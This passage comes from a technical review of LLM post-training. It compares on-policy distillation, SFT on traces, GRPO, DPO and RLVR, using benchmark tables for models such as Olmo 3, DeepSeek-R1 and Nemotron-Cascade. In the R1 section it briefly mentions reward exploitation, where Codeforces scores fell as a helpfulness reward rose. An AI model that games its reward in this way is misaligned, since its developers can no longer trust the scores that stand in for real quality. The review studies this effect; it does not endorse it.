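| Reinforcement learning on all domains together | 52.7 | 63.8 | 94.6 | 48.8 | 0.882 |
| Reinforcement learning on one domain after another | 48.5 | 61.9 | 95.8 | 47.8 | 0.775 |
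| SFT on stored teacher traces | 51.6 | 63.4 | 93.4 | 45.8 | 0.824 |
| On-policy distillation | 51.5 | 65.3 | 93.8 | 50.4 | 0.937 |

On-policy distillation did better overall than SFT on stored traces, mostly because of software engineering, where it closed 95% of the gap and SFT closed 65%. SFT was slightly better at following instructions when a second benchmark is included, and the two were level on AIME 2025. This pattern fits exposure bias, since a software task involves many steps and an early error can affect all the later ones. The researchers tested their own method on only three domains, so a comparison by another team would be valuable.

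Distillation also needed fewer examples. It reached the teacher's level with about 25,000 instruction-following samples and 30,000 software samples, while joint reinforcement learning needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each domain to get close. But the distillation figures don't include the reinforcement learning that produced the teachers.

*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* gives results for a much larger model, with 309 billion parameters. On AIME 2025 the merged model scored 94.1, just above its best teacher's 93.9, and on SWE-bench Verified it scored 73.4, just below the teacher's 74.2. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, it scored 45.4 against the teacher's 51.7. In creative writing its score dropped from 90.1 to 86.2, even though the best teacher was the student's own earlier version. The table that Ma and colleagues later published for the same model covers only benchmarks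 with teachers trained by reinforcement learning, so it omits BrowseComp and creative writing.

DeepSeek-AI and NVIDIA combined the method with reinforcement learning differently. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a stage of reinforcement learning on several domains at once. For V4, DeepSeek-AI kept most of the V3.2 pipeline but replaced that stage with on-policy distillation. Each teacher is still trained with SFT and then GRPO. DeepSeek-AI also trained specialists with different length penalties for different levels of reasoning effort, so that the final model could give either quick or long responses.

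NVIDIA kept reinforcement learning on mixed tasks and added distillation afterwards. As the team added more kinds of task, each one contributed fewer samples to a training batch and gave a weaker signal. NVIDIA therefore trained more than ten teachers and distilled them into the model produced by the mixed stage. It then trained new teachers from the improved student and repeated the process, so each generation of teachers started from a stronger model.

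### Variations in newer reports

Developers have continued to use on-policy distillation since June 2026, but they disagree on the details. *Motif 3* (August 2026) and *Micius-Flash* (November 2026) both describe a student model that learns from several specialist models on text the student generates. The table compares their choices with earlier ones.

| Source | Teachers | Tokens compared at each position | Reward for the outcome |
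|---|---|---|---|
| *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* | several | the one the student wrote | yes |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | more than ten | whole vocabulary | no |
| *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* | twelve | whole vocabulary | no |
| *Motif 3* | seven | the one the student wrote | no |
| *Micius-Flash* | four | the teacher's 32 likeliest, with the rest grouped together | no |

Motif 3's developers had software that could compare the whole vocabulary but chose the less demanding option, so DeepSeek-AI's concern about noise has not persuaded everyone. Micius-Flash learns from its own text but uses forward KL, which shows that developers can choose the divergence separately from which model writes the text. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) reports that the teachers for Xiaomi's next model, MiMo-V2.5, include a frozen copy of the student. This helps to limit unwanted changes on prompts where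 the other teachers would push the student toward unfamiliar outputs.

Developers still train some models on stored traces. *K2-Horizon* (November 2026) reverses the usual order by applying SFT after reinforcement learning for three of its models, including the largest, which has 375 billion parameters. The traces came mainly from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, and for much of this stage the developers used all of them without checking whether the answers were correct. Stored traces are the easier option when the teacher belongs to another developer, because SFT on them needs only the teacher's text, while on-policy distillation needs the teacher's token probabilities and, in its usual form, a shared vocabulary.

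### Where preferences still come in

Developers still need a way to judge responses that a verifier cannot check, such as writing and conversation, but they now collect fewer direct human comparisons to do so.

| Model | How developers judge open-ended responses | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | reward model trained on another model's preferences | last 400 steps of the final reinforcement learning |
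| MAI-Thinking-1 | reward model trained on human preferences, plus AI judges and verifiers | helpfulness and safety specialist; final reinforcement learning |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | AI judge with rubrics and reference answers | reinforcement learning of teachers |
| DeepSeek-V4 | the model itself, guided by rubrics | reinforcement learning of teachers |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | reward model that picks the best of several responses from GLM-5 | selecting chat data for SFT |

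MAI-Thinking-1 is the clearest case of RLHF in its original sense, because people made all the comparisons used to train its reward model. For R1's helpfulness reward, DeepSeek-AI had DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair of responses four times, with the order randomised, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. It also trained a separate safety model on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe.

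For V4, DeepSeek-AI stopped using reward models that output a single number. The model that writes the responses also grades them against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both skills together. DeepSeek-AI reports better performance with only a small set of human annotations. This saves human work, but a model that grades its own responses may overlook the same faults it makes when writing them. Rubrics and human annotations give the grader some outside reference, though they cannot cover every fault.

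In V4 and MiMo-V2-Flash, these judgements first influence the teachers. The final model learns the resulting preferences by matching the teachers' token probabilities, so human preferences can affect its behaviour even when the last stage of training uses no preference data.

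## Imitating good traces compared with reinforcement learning on the same problems

Most of these recipes combine trace training with reinforcement learning, so a finished model's score does not show how much each contributed. A fair comparison starts from the same model and uses the same problems and verifier. A single SFT step on fresh correct traces is a reinforcement learning step, so the differences come mainly from how each method treats wrong answers and what happens over many steps.

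### One group of eight answers

GRPO samples a group of answers to one problem and gives each an advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose three of eight answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation 0.484, which gives these weights:

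| Method | Each correct answer | Each wrong answer | Sum over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the three correct answers | +1 | 0 | +3 |
| GRPO | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0 |

Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If $g$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability at the time of sampling, GRPO maximises the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(g\,A,\ \text{clip}(g,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

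where the clip function keeps $g$ within the stated range. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token in a correct answer brings no further gain once its probability has risen by a fifth, for example from 10% to 12%. Many versions also subtract a KL penalty.

The sums in the last column affect answers that the model did not sample. If each complete answer had its own adjustable score, with higher scores meaning higher probabilities, SFT on the three correct answers would lower the scores of all unsampled answers, including correct ones. Under GRPO the weights cancel, so the first step would leave those scores unchanged and lower only the scores of the five wrong answers. Averaged over all possible groups, the two methods change the scores in the same direction, but real training uses only a few answers per problem. Answers in a neural network also share parameters, so the cancellation is only approximate.

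If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and GRPO learns nothing from the problem.

### RAFT, GRPO and PPO with the same verifier

Xiong and colleagues ran this comparison on math problems from a collection of about 860,000. In each iteration, the current model wrote four answers to each of 1,024 problems. The researchers tuned every algorithm separately and averaged accuracy over three benchmarks. REINFORCE is the simplest of the algorithms in the table that learn from wrong answers. It gives each answer a reward of +1 or −1 without comparing it with the others in its group.

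| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT with limited importance weights | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| REINFORCE without all-right or all-wrong problems | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT trains only on correct answers, yet it achieved 88% of GRPO's gain on the Qwen model and 84% on the Llama model. Adding importance weights raised these shares to 99% and 95%. Learning from wrong answers did not always help, since REINFORCE, which trains on them, did worse than plain RAFT on the Llama model.

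Xiong and colleagues added GRPO's features to REINFORCE separately, using the Llama model, to find out why GRPO performs better. Dropping problems with only wrong answers helped most, while dropping problems with only right answers or dividing by the standard deviation did little. They conclude that GRPO does well mainly because it discards problems on which every attempt failed. This explanation is incomplete, because subtracting the group mean also gives those problems zero weight but did not improve REINFORCE on its own.

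Training on wrong answers also seems to keep the model exploring. RAFT with importance weights learned faster than GRPO for roughly the first 100 iterations, then slowed as its choices became less random, and GRPO overtook it.

### Learning from a teacher's failed attempts

Wrong answers can be useful even when another model wrote them. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Negative Signals*, fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 78,000 correct traces from R1. They then trained it on 53,000 pairs, each with a correct trace $y_w$ and a wrong trace $y_l$ for the same problem. This second stage, called REDI, minimises

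$$-\frac{\log \pi(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} + \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}$$

where $|y|$ is the length of a trace in tokens and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly training pushes away from the wrong trace. At $\alpha = 0$ this is SFT. At $\alpha = 1$ training easily collapsed, with the probabilities of correct and wrong traces both falling sharply, probably because the two kinds of trace resemble each other.

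REDI raised the average score on five benchmarks from 45.8 to 49.5, and AIME 2024 from 21.9 to 28.1. DeepSeek's model of this size, trained on 800,000 examples, averaged 48.6. More SFT on the same correct traces would probably not have produced REDI's gain, since accuracy had levelled off after about five passes. But the second stage also trained the model further on problems that R1 had failed at least once, so the wrong traces may not account for the whole gain.

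### Distillation from a stronger model

In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI compared distillation with direct reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model. The model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when trained with SFT on R1's data instead.

This is strong evidence that distillation is a good way to train a small model when a better one exists. It does not show that imitation is a better learning method, because R1 is much larger and had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. R1's traces contained solutions that the student might never have found, and the comparison leaves out the compute used to train R1. In Xiong and colleagues' experiment, each model learned from its own answers under both methods, and the gap almost disappeared.

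How much a teacher model's traces help depends on the student model. In *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) trained four models that can read images, using problems from the same sources for SFT and GRPO. The SFT traces came from Qwen2.5-VL models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The table shows average scores on four visual mathematics benchmarks.

| Student | Before training | SFT | GRPO | SFT, then GRPO |
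|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3 | 33.0 | 31.4 | 34.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1 | 47.7 | 45.7 | 50.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5 | 49.6 | 47.8 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9 | 53.6 | 54.2 | 55.2 |

SFT worked better for the three weaker students and GRPO slightly better for the strongest. The researchers attribute this to weak models producing too few correct answers for reinforcement learning to reinforce. The strongest student was also one of the two teachers that produced the traces, so it had less to learn from them. Using both methods in turn gave the highest score in every row.

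### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues used pass@k at large k to test whether RLVR lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| GRPO steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
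|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The trained model was far more likely to succeed on its first attempt, but it solved fewer problems than the base model when both had 256 attempts at each. The team found similar patterns in programming and visual reasoning. Another pair of models showed almost no sign of new ability on AIME 2024. The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

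Because a model could reach some answers by luck with so many attempts, Yue and colleagues read the traces for the hardest AIME problems that the base model had solved. After setting aside one unclear case, they found at least one sound trace for five of six problems. They conclude that current RLVR makes existing reasoning paths easier to sample and does not create new ones. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1's traces stayed clearly above its base model throughout the pass@k curve.

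Their results are better evidence that long training reduces coverage than that the base model sets a firm ceiling. After 150 steps, pass@256 had hardly changed, and three of the six algorithms they compared ended very slightly above the base model on the new problems.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a fall in pass@256 can hide real gains. A problem with pass rate $p$ has a pass@256 of $1-(1-p)^{256}$, which is practically 100% at $p = 1/8$. Once a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, further training on it cannot raise pass@256 but can still make the model's answers less varied. In their experiment, training from epoch 5 to epoch 20 raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

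The argument is a little too strong for problems the model very rarely solves. A problem with a true pass rate of 0.5% will occasionally yield a correct answer in eight attempts, but its pass@256 is only about 72%, so it can still improve. Chen and colleagues also found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary RLVR, while a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable.

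When the team updated the model only on problems where none of the eight answers was correct, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. Such updates can only push the model away from wrong answers. But Xiong and colleagues found that including these problems hurt average accuracy. Moving probability towards untried answers may help a model find rare solutions while making it less reliable on a single attempt.

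The effect of longer training depends on the domain. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) discusses earlier evidence that prolonged RLVR can expand what a model solves in unfamiliar domains, where the base model is weak. It reports that many RLVR-trained models stay close to a linear approximation of their base model, with little change in their internal features, and proposes that longer training lets them move beyond this. Coverage can also rise slightly on easy problems. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) found that the pass@256 of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on GSM8K rose from 94.5% to 96.9% over 13 checkpoints. They still favour the view that RLVR mostly improves reliability, because the base model could already solve nearly all the problems and the model's internal signals of reasoning errors hardly changed.

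### Better traces without training

If reinforcement learning mainly makes good existing answers more likely, a better way of sampling from the base model might achieve the same result. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this by sampling from the power distribution, which is computed by raising the probability $p$ of each complete response to the fourth power and rescaling the results to add up to 1. This makes likely responses much more likely and unlikely ones rarer.

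Sampling at low temperature also favours likely text, but it raises the probability of each next token to a power regardless of where that token leads. Suppose a model can begin a solution in two ways. Starting with algebra leads to one complete response, with a probability of 40%. Starting with a guess leads to three different responses, each with a probability of 20%. The table shows how often each method would start with algebra.

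| Sampling method | Relative weights, algebra : guess | Chance of starting with algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.4 : 0.6 | 40% |
| Low temperature, fourth power | 0.4⁴ : 0.6⁴ | 16% |
| Power distribution, fourth power | 0.4⁴ : 3 × 0.2⁴ | 84% |

The power distribution favours a first step that leads to one strong continuation over a step that leads to many weak ones. Nobody can calculate it exactly for real text, because that would require adding up every possible response. Karan and Du approximate it with Metropolis-Hastings, a standard method for sampling from distributions whose total is unknown:

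1. Generate the next block of 192 tokens.
2. Choose a random position in the text so far and regenerate everything after it, up to the end of the block.
3. Accept the new version $x'$ in place of the old one $x$ with the probability given below.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then return to step 1 until the response is complete.

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{p(x')^4\, q(x \mid x')}{p(x)^4\, q(x' \mid x)}\right)$$

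Here $q(x' \mid x)$ is the probability of proposing $x'$ when the current text is $x$, and the two $q$ terms correct for some versions being proposed more often than others. With enough repetitions, the samples follow the power distribution. The method needs no verifier and doesn't change the model's parameters. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with GRPO training on MATH problems for comparison.

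| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Power sampling came close to GRPO on mathematics and science and beat it on programming, which the GRPO training did not include. It also had higher pass@k than GRPO for k above 1. However, low temperature alone accounts for two-thirds of GRPO's gain on MATH500, so comparisons with ordinary sampling overstate the benefit of both methods. Power sampling generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH500, although *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that is 7 to 40 times faster with similar accuracy.

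Power sampling falls well short of GRPO on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on three models. On MATH-500, power sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of GRPO's gain over sampling at a moderately low temperature. On AIME 2024, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model scored 9.6% with power sampling, 10.0% with standard sampling and 23.1% after GRPO. Power sampling also left more responses without a final answer within the 8,192-token limit. Making likely text more likely therefore cannot explain most of what GRPO added on these problems.

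Zhang and colleagues recovered 90.5% of the trained model's gain on 120 AIME problems by changing about 4% of the base model's tokens. They let the base model write each response but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain, while inserting "Wait" by fixed rules made the base model much worse.

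With 256 attempts, the base model did about as well as the trained model, as in the experiments by Yue and colleagues. Each solved about 61% of the problems, while the mixture solved 67.5%. The mixture's lead was statistically significant over the trained model but not over the base model. The trained model had learned useful choices, but its loss of variety may have hidden some of their value when the models had many attempts.

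### Transfer to other tasks

Several studies have found that SFT generalises less well than reinforcement learning. Chu and colleagues concluded that "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", and Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics helped with other tasks, while SFT reduced performance on tasks that need little reasoning. Yu, He and colleagues, who summarise both studies, found in their own experiments that SFT on visual problems transferred better than GRPO to text-only tests. They suspect that the traces matter, because traces very unlike the model's own writing can damage its performance on other tasks.

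The choice of teacher matters for text models too. Li and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, one on traces from R1 and one on traces from gpt-oss-120b. Both scored 95.0% on MATH500, but on the harder BeyondAIME test they scored 16.7% and 23.9%. Researchers who use only one teacher could easily mistake that teacher's weaknesses for a limitation of SFT.

Reinforcement learning does not transfer reliably either. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 open models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 3.6 points in the domains the models had trained on and fell by 1.5 points elsewhere, but the results differed greatly between models. The team then trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each, one in mathematics, one in code and one in general reasoning. None improved significantly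 outside its own domain, and the mathematics and code copies got significantly worse outside theirs. Skills did transfer between mathematics and code, which both require precise steps, but not from these to law, finance or medicine. The study had no SFT group, so it does not show which method generalises better.

### Where Olmo 3 loses diversity

Olmo 3's public checkpoints let researchers measure how each post-training stage changes the variety of a model's answers. For *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 answers per prompt from the 7-billion-parameter models on 15 kinds of task. They removed any reasoning traces and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

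| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (writes traces) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (no SFT or DPO) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its diversity when it learned to imitate traces from just two teachers. The Instruct version starts from the Think version after SFT, but a second round of SFT on more varied data restored some of the diversity. Preventing the Think models from writing a trace did not restore diversity, so the loss came from training, not the response format.

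Less diversity is sometimes an improvement, because a model that makes fewer mistakes gives fewer different wrong answers. Among correct answers alone, 38% of the diversity loss remained on MBPP, a programming test, but 83% remained on IFEval. RL-Zero kept more variety partly because it learned less. Its versions scored between 49% and 61% on GSM8K with a single attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

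RL-Zero's high diversity need not contradict the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. Karouzos and colleagues compared final answers, and reinforcement learning can reduce the variety of reasoning much more than the variety of answers. Among 16 responses to each AIME problem, Zhang and colleagues counted an average of 15.6 different openings from their base model and 3.2 after GRPO, while the average number of different final answers fell only from 9.4 to 8.0.

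## Measured gains of each stage within the same model

A few developers have scored the same model after each stage of its training. This avoids the main problem with comparing finished models from different companies, which is that they differ in base model, data and training all at once. The three most useful sets of scores, for Olmo 3, DeepSeek-R1 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade, date from 2025. Current models score far higher, so the size of the gain at each stage matters more here than the final scores.

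### Olmo 3 Think

Ettinger and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter Think model on reasoning traces, then with DPO, and then with reinforcement learning. They released it after 750 reinforcement learning steps and later continued the same run to 2,300 steps for Olmo 3.1.

| Benchmark | SFT on traces | DPO | Reinforcement learning, 750 steps | Reinforcement learning, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
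| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench (unfamiliar instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

DPO produced most of the later gain in programming, and reinforcement learning produced all of the gain in following instructions. Both helped with mathematics. Across repeated evaluations, the standard deviation was about 0.3 points on LiveCodeBench, 0.5 on AIME 2024 and 1.2 on AlpacaEval. The last small drop on LiveCodeBench is therefore noise, while the changes in chat are not. These figures cover only repeated testing, and repeated training runs could vary more.

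By the end of the longer run, after 2,300 steps, the larger model had lost its entire AlpacaEval gain from DPO. This happened even though about a fifth of the reinforcement learning prompts were general chat, scored by a judge model, partly to prevent such a loss. In an experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model, training only on instruction following raised IFEval but lowered AlpacaEval, and mixing in other tasks avoided the drop.

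The DPO column measures the effect of preference optimisation as a training method, without human preferences. For each of 200,000 prompts, the team took the preferred response from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about one-fiftieth the size. No person or judge model compared the two, because the team assumed that the larger model's response was better.

This is an informative test of the method because Ettinger and colleagues also trained a version of the model to imitate the preferred responses. They started both versions from the same 7-billion-parameter checkpoint.

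| Training | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 |
| More SFT, on the preferred responses | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 |
| DPO, on preferred and rejected responses | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 |

Training the model to imitate these responses made it worse, but using the same responses in DPO preference pairs made it better. The teacher, Qwen3 32B, averages 83.2 on these benchmarks, so it was not simply too weak. The team suspects that its responses were less useful than the traces the student had already learned from. DPO also raised pass@k on AIME for every k tested, up to 32, so it did more than make the model reliable on problems it could already solve. Xu and colleagues saw a similar benefit when they trained on R1's failed attempts after SFT had stopped helping.

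### What the traces themselves added

Olmo 3's stage-by-stage scores begin after trace training, so they don't measure the gain from that stage. Karouzos and colleagues partly filled this gap by testing the 7-billion-parameter base model alongside the later checkpoints.

| Test | Base model, one attempt | Base model, at least one of 16 correct | After SFT on traces, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
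| GSM8K | 56.0 | 94.8 | 92 |
| MATH, algebra | 50.0 | 75.6 | 76.4 |
| MATH, geometry | 20.5 | 50.3 | 50 |

Trace training added 26 to 36 points. The later stages changed these scores little. The algebra score was 74.6 after DPO and 76.8 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model added at most 5 points on GSM8K.

After SFT, the model did about as well with one attempt as the base model did with 16, so much of the gain was in reliability. A majority vote over 16 answers raised the base model to 80.4% on GSM8K without further training. Some of the gain from SFT came from solving new problems, as the share of geometry problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 50.3% to 59.5%.

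Traces may have contributed more or less than these numbers suggest. The base model had already seen traces in mid-training, which hides part of their effect. But Karouzos and colleagues found that between 7% and 30% of the MATH test problems overlapped with the post-training data, which could have inflated the gain on MATH. The overlap for GSM8K was at most 2%, so its 36-point gain is the most reliable of the three, though GSM8K is also the easiest test. None of these results measures how much traces added on AIME.

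### DeepSeek-R1

The later version of *DeepSeek-R1* has scores for R1-Zero, for three intermediate checkpoints and for the finished R1.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Cold-start SFT | Reasoning reinforcement learning | SFT on 800,000 examples | Final reinforcement learning (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
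| Codeforces rating (contests) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| Aider-Polyglot (software engineering) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (difficult user requests) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

**Cold-start traces.** SFT on a few thousand traces raised the base model's AIME score by about 43 points, from 15.6% at the start of R1-Zero's training. R1-Zero had written those traces, but SFT passed on only part of R1-Zero's ability. More surprisingly, the fine-tuned model's chat scores were far above R1-Zero's before any preference training, probably because DeepSeek-AI had rewritten the traces and answers in a clearer, more conversational style.

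The reasoning reinforcement learning stage added 15 points on AIME, 6 on LiveCodeBench and 19 on Aider-Polyglot. It left IFEval unchanged, and scores rose on one of the two chat benchmarks and fell on the other.

**SFT on 800,000 examples.** DeepSeek-AI trained this model from the base model rather than from the previous checkpoint, as *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) points out. The scores therefore compare two ways of training the same base model. SFT alone brought the base model to 78.1% on AIME, slightly above the 74.0% of the checkpoint that generated most of the reasoning traces. DeepSeek-AI attributes the improvement on AlpacaEval and Aider-Polyglot to the general and software-engineering examples in the mixture, so selected reasoning traces don't explain the whole difference.

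The final reinforcement learning stage raised AlpacaEval by 25.5 points and ArenaHard by 16.7, but AIME and LiveCodeBench by less than 2. DeepSeek-AI's table doesn't isolate the effect of preference rewards, which were added only near the end of the stage, because it has no checkpoint from just before then. The Codeforces rating also rose by 283 points, its largest gain in any stage. That gain is more likely to have come from the steps before preference rewards were added, because in DeepSeek-AI's example of reward exploitation, Codeforces performance fell as the helpfulness reward rose.

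The chat gains should also be discounted somewhat, because R1 trained on a signal much like the one in the test. DeepSeek-V3 judged the comparisons behind the helpfulness reward using ArenaHard's prompt format, and ArenaHard also uses a language model as its judge. There is some evidence that people liked R1's responses too. In January 2025, R1 tied for first place in the style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous responses. That ranking covers only the finished model, so it cannot show how much the last stage contributed.

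### Nemotron-Cascade

Human preferences had a larger role in a third case. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes two NVIDIA models built on Qwen3 base models. After SFT on traces, the team ran five stages of reinforcement learning: RLHF, instruction following, mathematics, competitive programming and software engineering. The team trained the reward model for RLHF on 82,000 pairs of responses. About 46,000 of these came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public collections of human judgements, and the rest were synthetic.

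| Benchmark | 8B after SFT | 8B final | 14B after SFT | 14B final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 72.8 | 80.1 | 81.1 | 83.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 56.7 | 71.1 | 63.1 | 74.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 26.1 | 37.2 | 34.5 | 43.1 |
| IFBench | 21.2 | 40.8 | 24.3 | 41.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 74.4 | 75.7 | 76.0 | 77.0 |
| ArenaHard | 70.0 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 89.5 |

The final IFBench score for the 8-billion-parameter model is the better of its results with and without a trace, so its measured gain may be slightly too high. Much as with Olmo 3, reinforcement learning added a lot in programming and instruction following, less in mathematics and very little in general knowledge.

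Wang and colleagues report that RLHF by itself improved mathematics and programming, even though they had removed prompts on both subjects. (In an early test, leaving the mathematics prompts in lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2 points.) They attribute the improvement to RLHF making responses less repetitive and wordy, which helped the model reason within its 64,000-token limit. This could raise accuracy without improving any step of the reasoning. If 6% of answers ran out of tokens and half of those would have been right, finishing them all would add 3 points. A user with a fixed token limit benefits whether or not the reasoning itself improves, but a higher limit would shrink this kind of gain.

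Preference rewards probably added little to reasoning in R1, where they came last, but seem to have added more in Nemotron-Cascade, where they came first. This suggests that a stage's measured gain depends partly on its position in the training order, although the two pipelines differ in many other ways.

### How order changes the credit

Ettinger and colleagues tested this with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. They ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning both with and without DPO beforehand.

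| Stages | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 | 70.1 |
| SFT, DPO | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 | 72.7 |
| SFT, reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 | 71.9 |
| SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 | 74.1 |

On AIME, DPO alone added 5.1 points and reinforcement learning alone added 4.8. Together they added only 6.6, because their benefits overlapped. In a table of successive stages, reinforcement learning would therefore appear to add only 1.5 points, less than a third of its gain without DPO. On IFEval, reinforcement learning helped at least as much after DPO as without it. These are single runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

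The starting point had a much larger effect in Olmo 3.1 Instruct, the 32-billion-parameter version that answers without a reasoning trace. Its AIME 2025 score was 8.2 after SFT, 23.3 after DPO and 57.9 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore added 34.6 points, compared with 7.4 over all 2,300 steps for the Think model. The two runs used different mixtures of prompts, but most of the gap more likely arose because SFT on long traces had already given the Think model much of what reinforcement learning gave the Instruct model. In both models, chat scores rose after DPO and fell after reinforcement learning. Instruct's AlpacaEval score went from 42.2 to 69.7 and then to 59.8.

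One partial correction is to measure the share of remaining errors each stage removes, since a model at 78% has less room to improve than one at 16%.

| Model and stage | Points gained on AIME | Share of remaining errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| R1, cold-start SFT | 43.4 | 51% |
| R1, reasoning reinforcement learning | 15.0 | 37% |
| R1, final reinforcement learning | 1.7 | 8% |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, DPO | 4.5 | 13% |
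| Olmo 3 Think 32B, first 750 steps of reinforcement learning | 1.8 | 6% |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, next 1,550 steps | 5.6 | 20% |

The R1 rows use AIME 2024 and the Olmo rows AIME 2025. Measured by the share of remaining errors removed, the gain from R1's reasoning stage looks much closer to the gain from its cold start. For Olmo 3, the last stretch of training removed the largest share, even though the fewest errors remained, so late stages can still add a substantial gain. The team stopped for lack of compute before performance had levelled off.

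A stage can also improve the final model in ways that don't show up in the score measured right after that stage. *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* (2026) compares five training strategies before and after RLVR and finds that accuracy before RLVR does not reliably predict accuracy after it. Developers who keep the highest-scoring checkpoint at each stage could therefore end up with a worse final model.

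### Teachers, tests and compute

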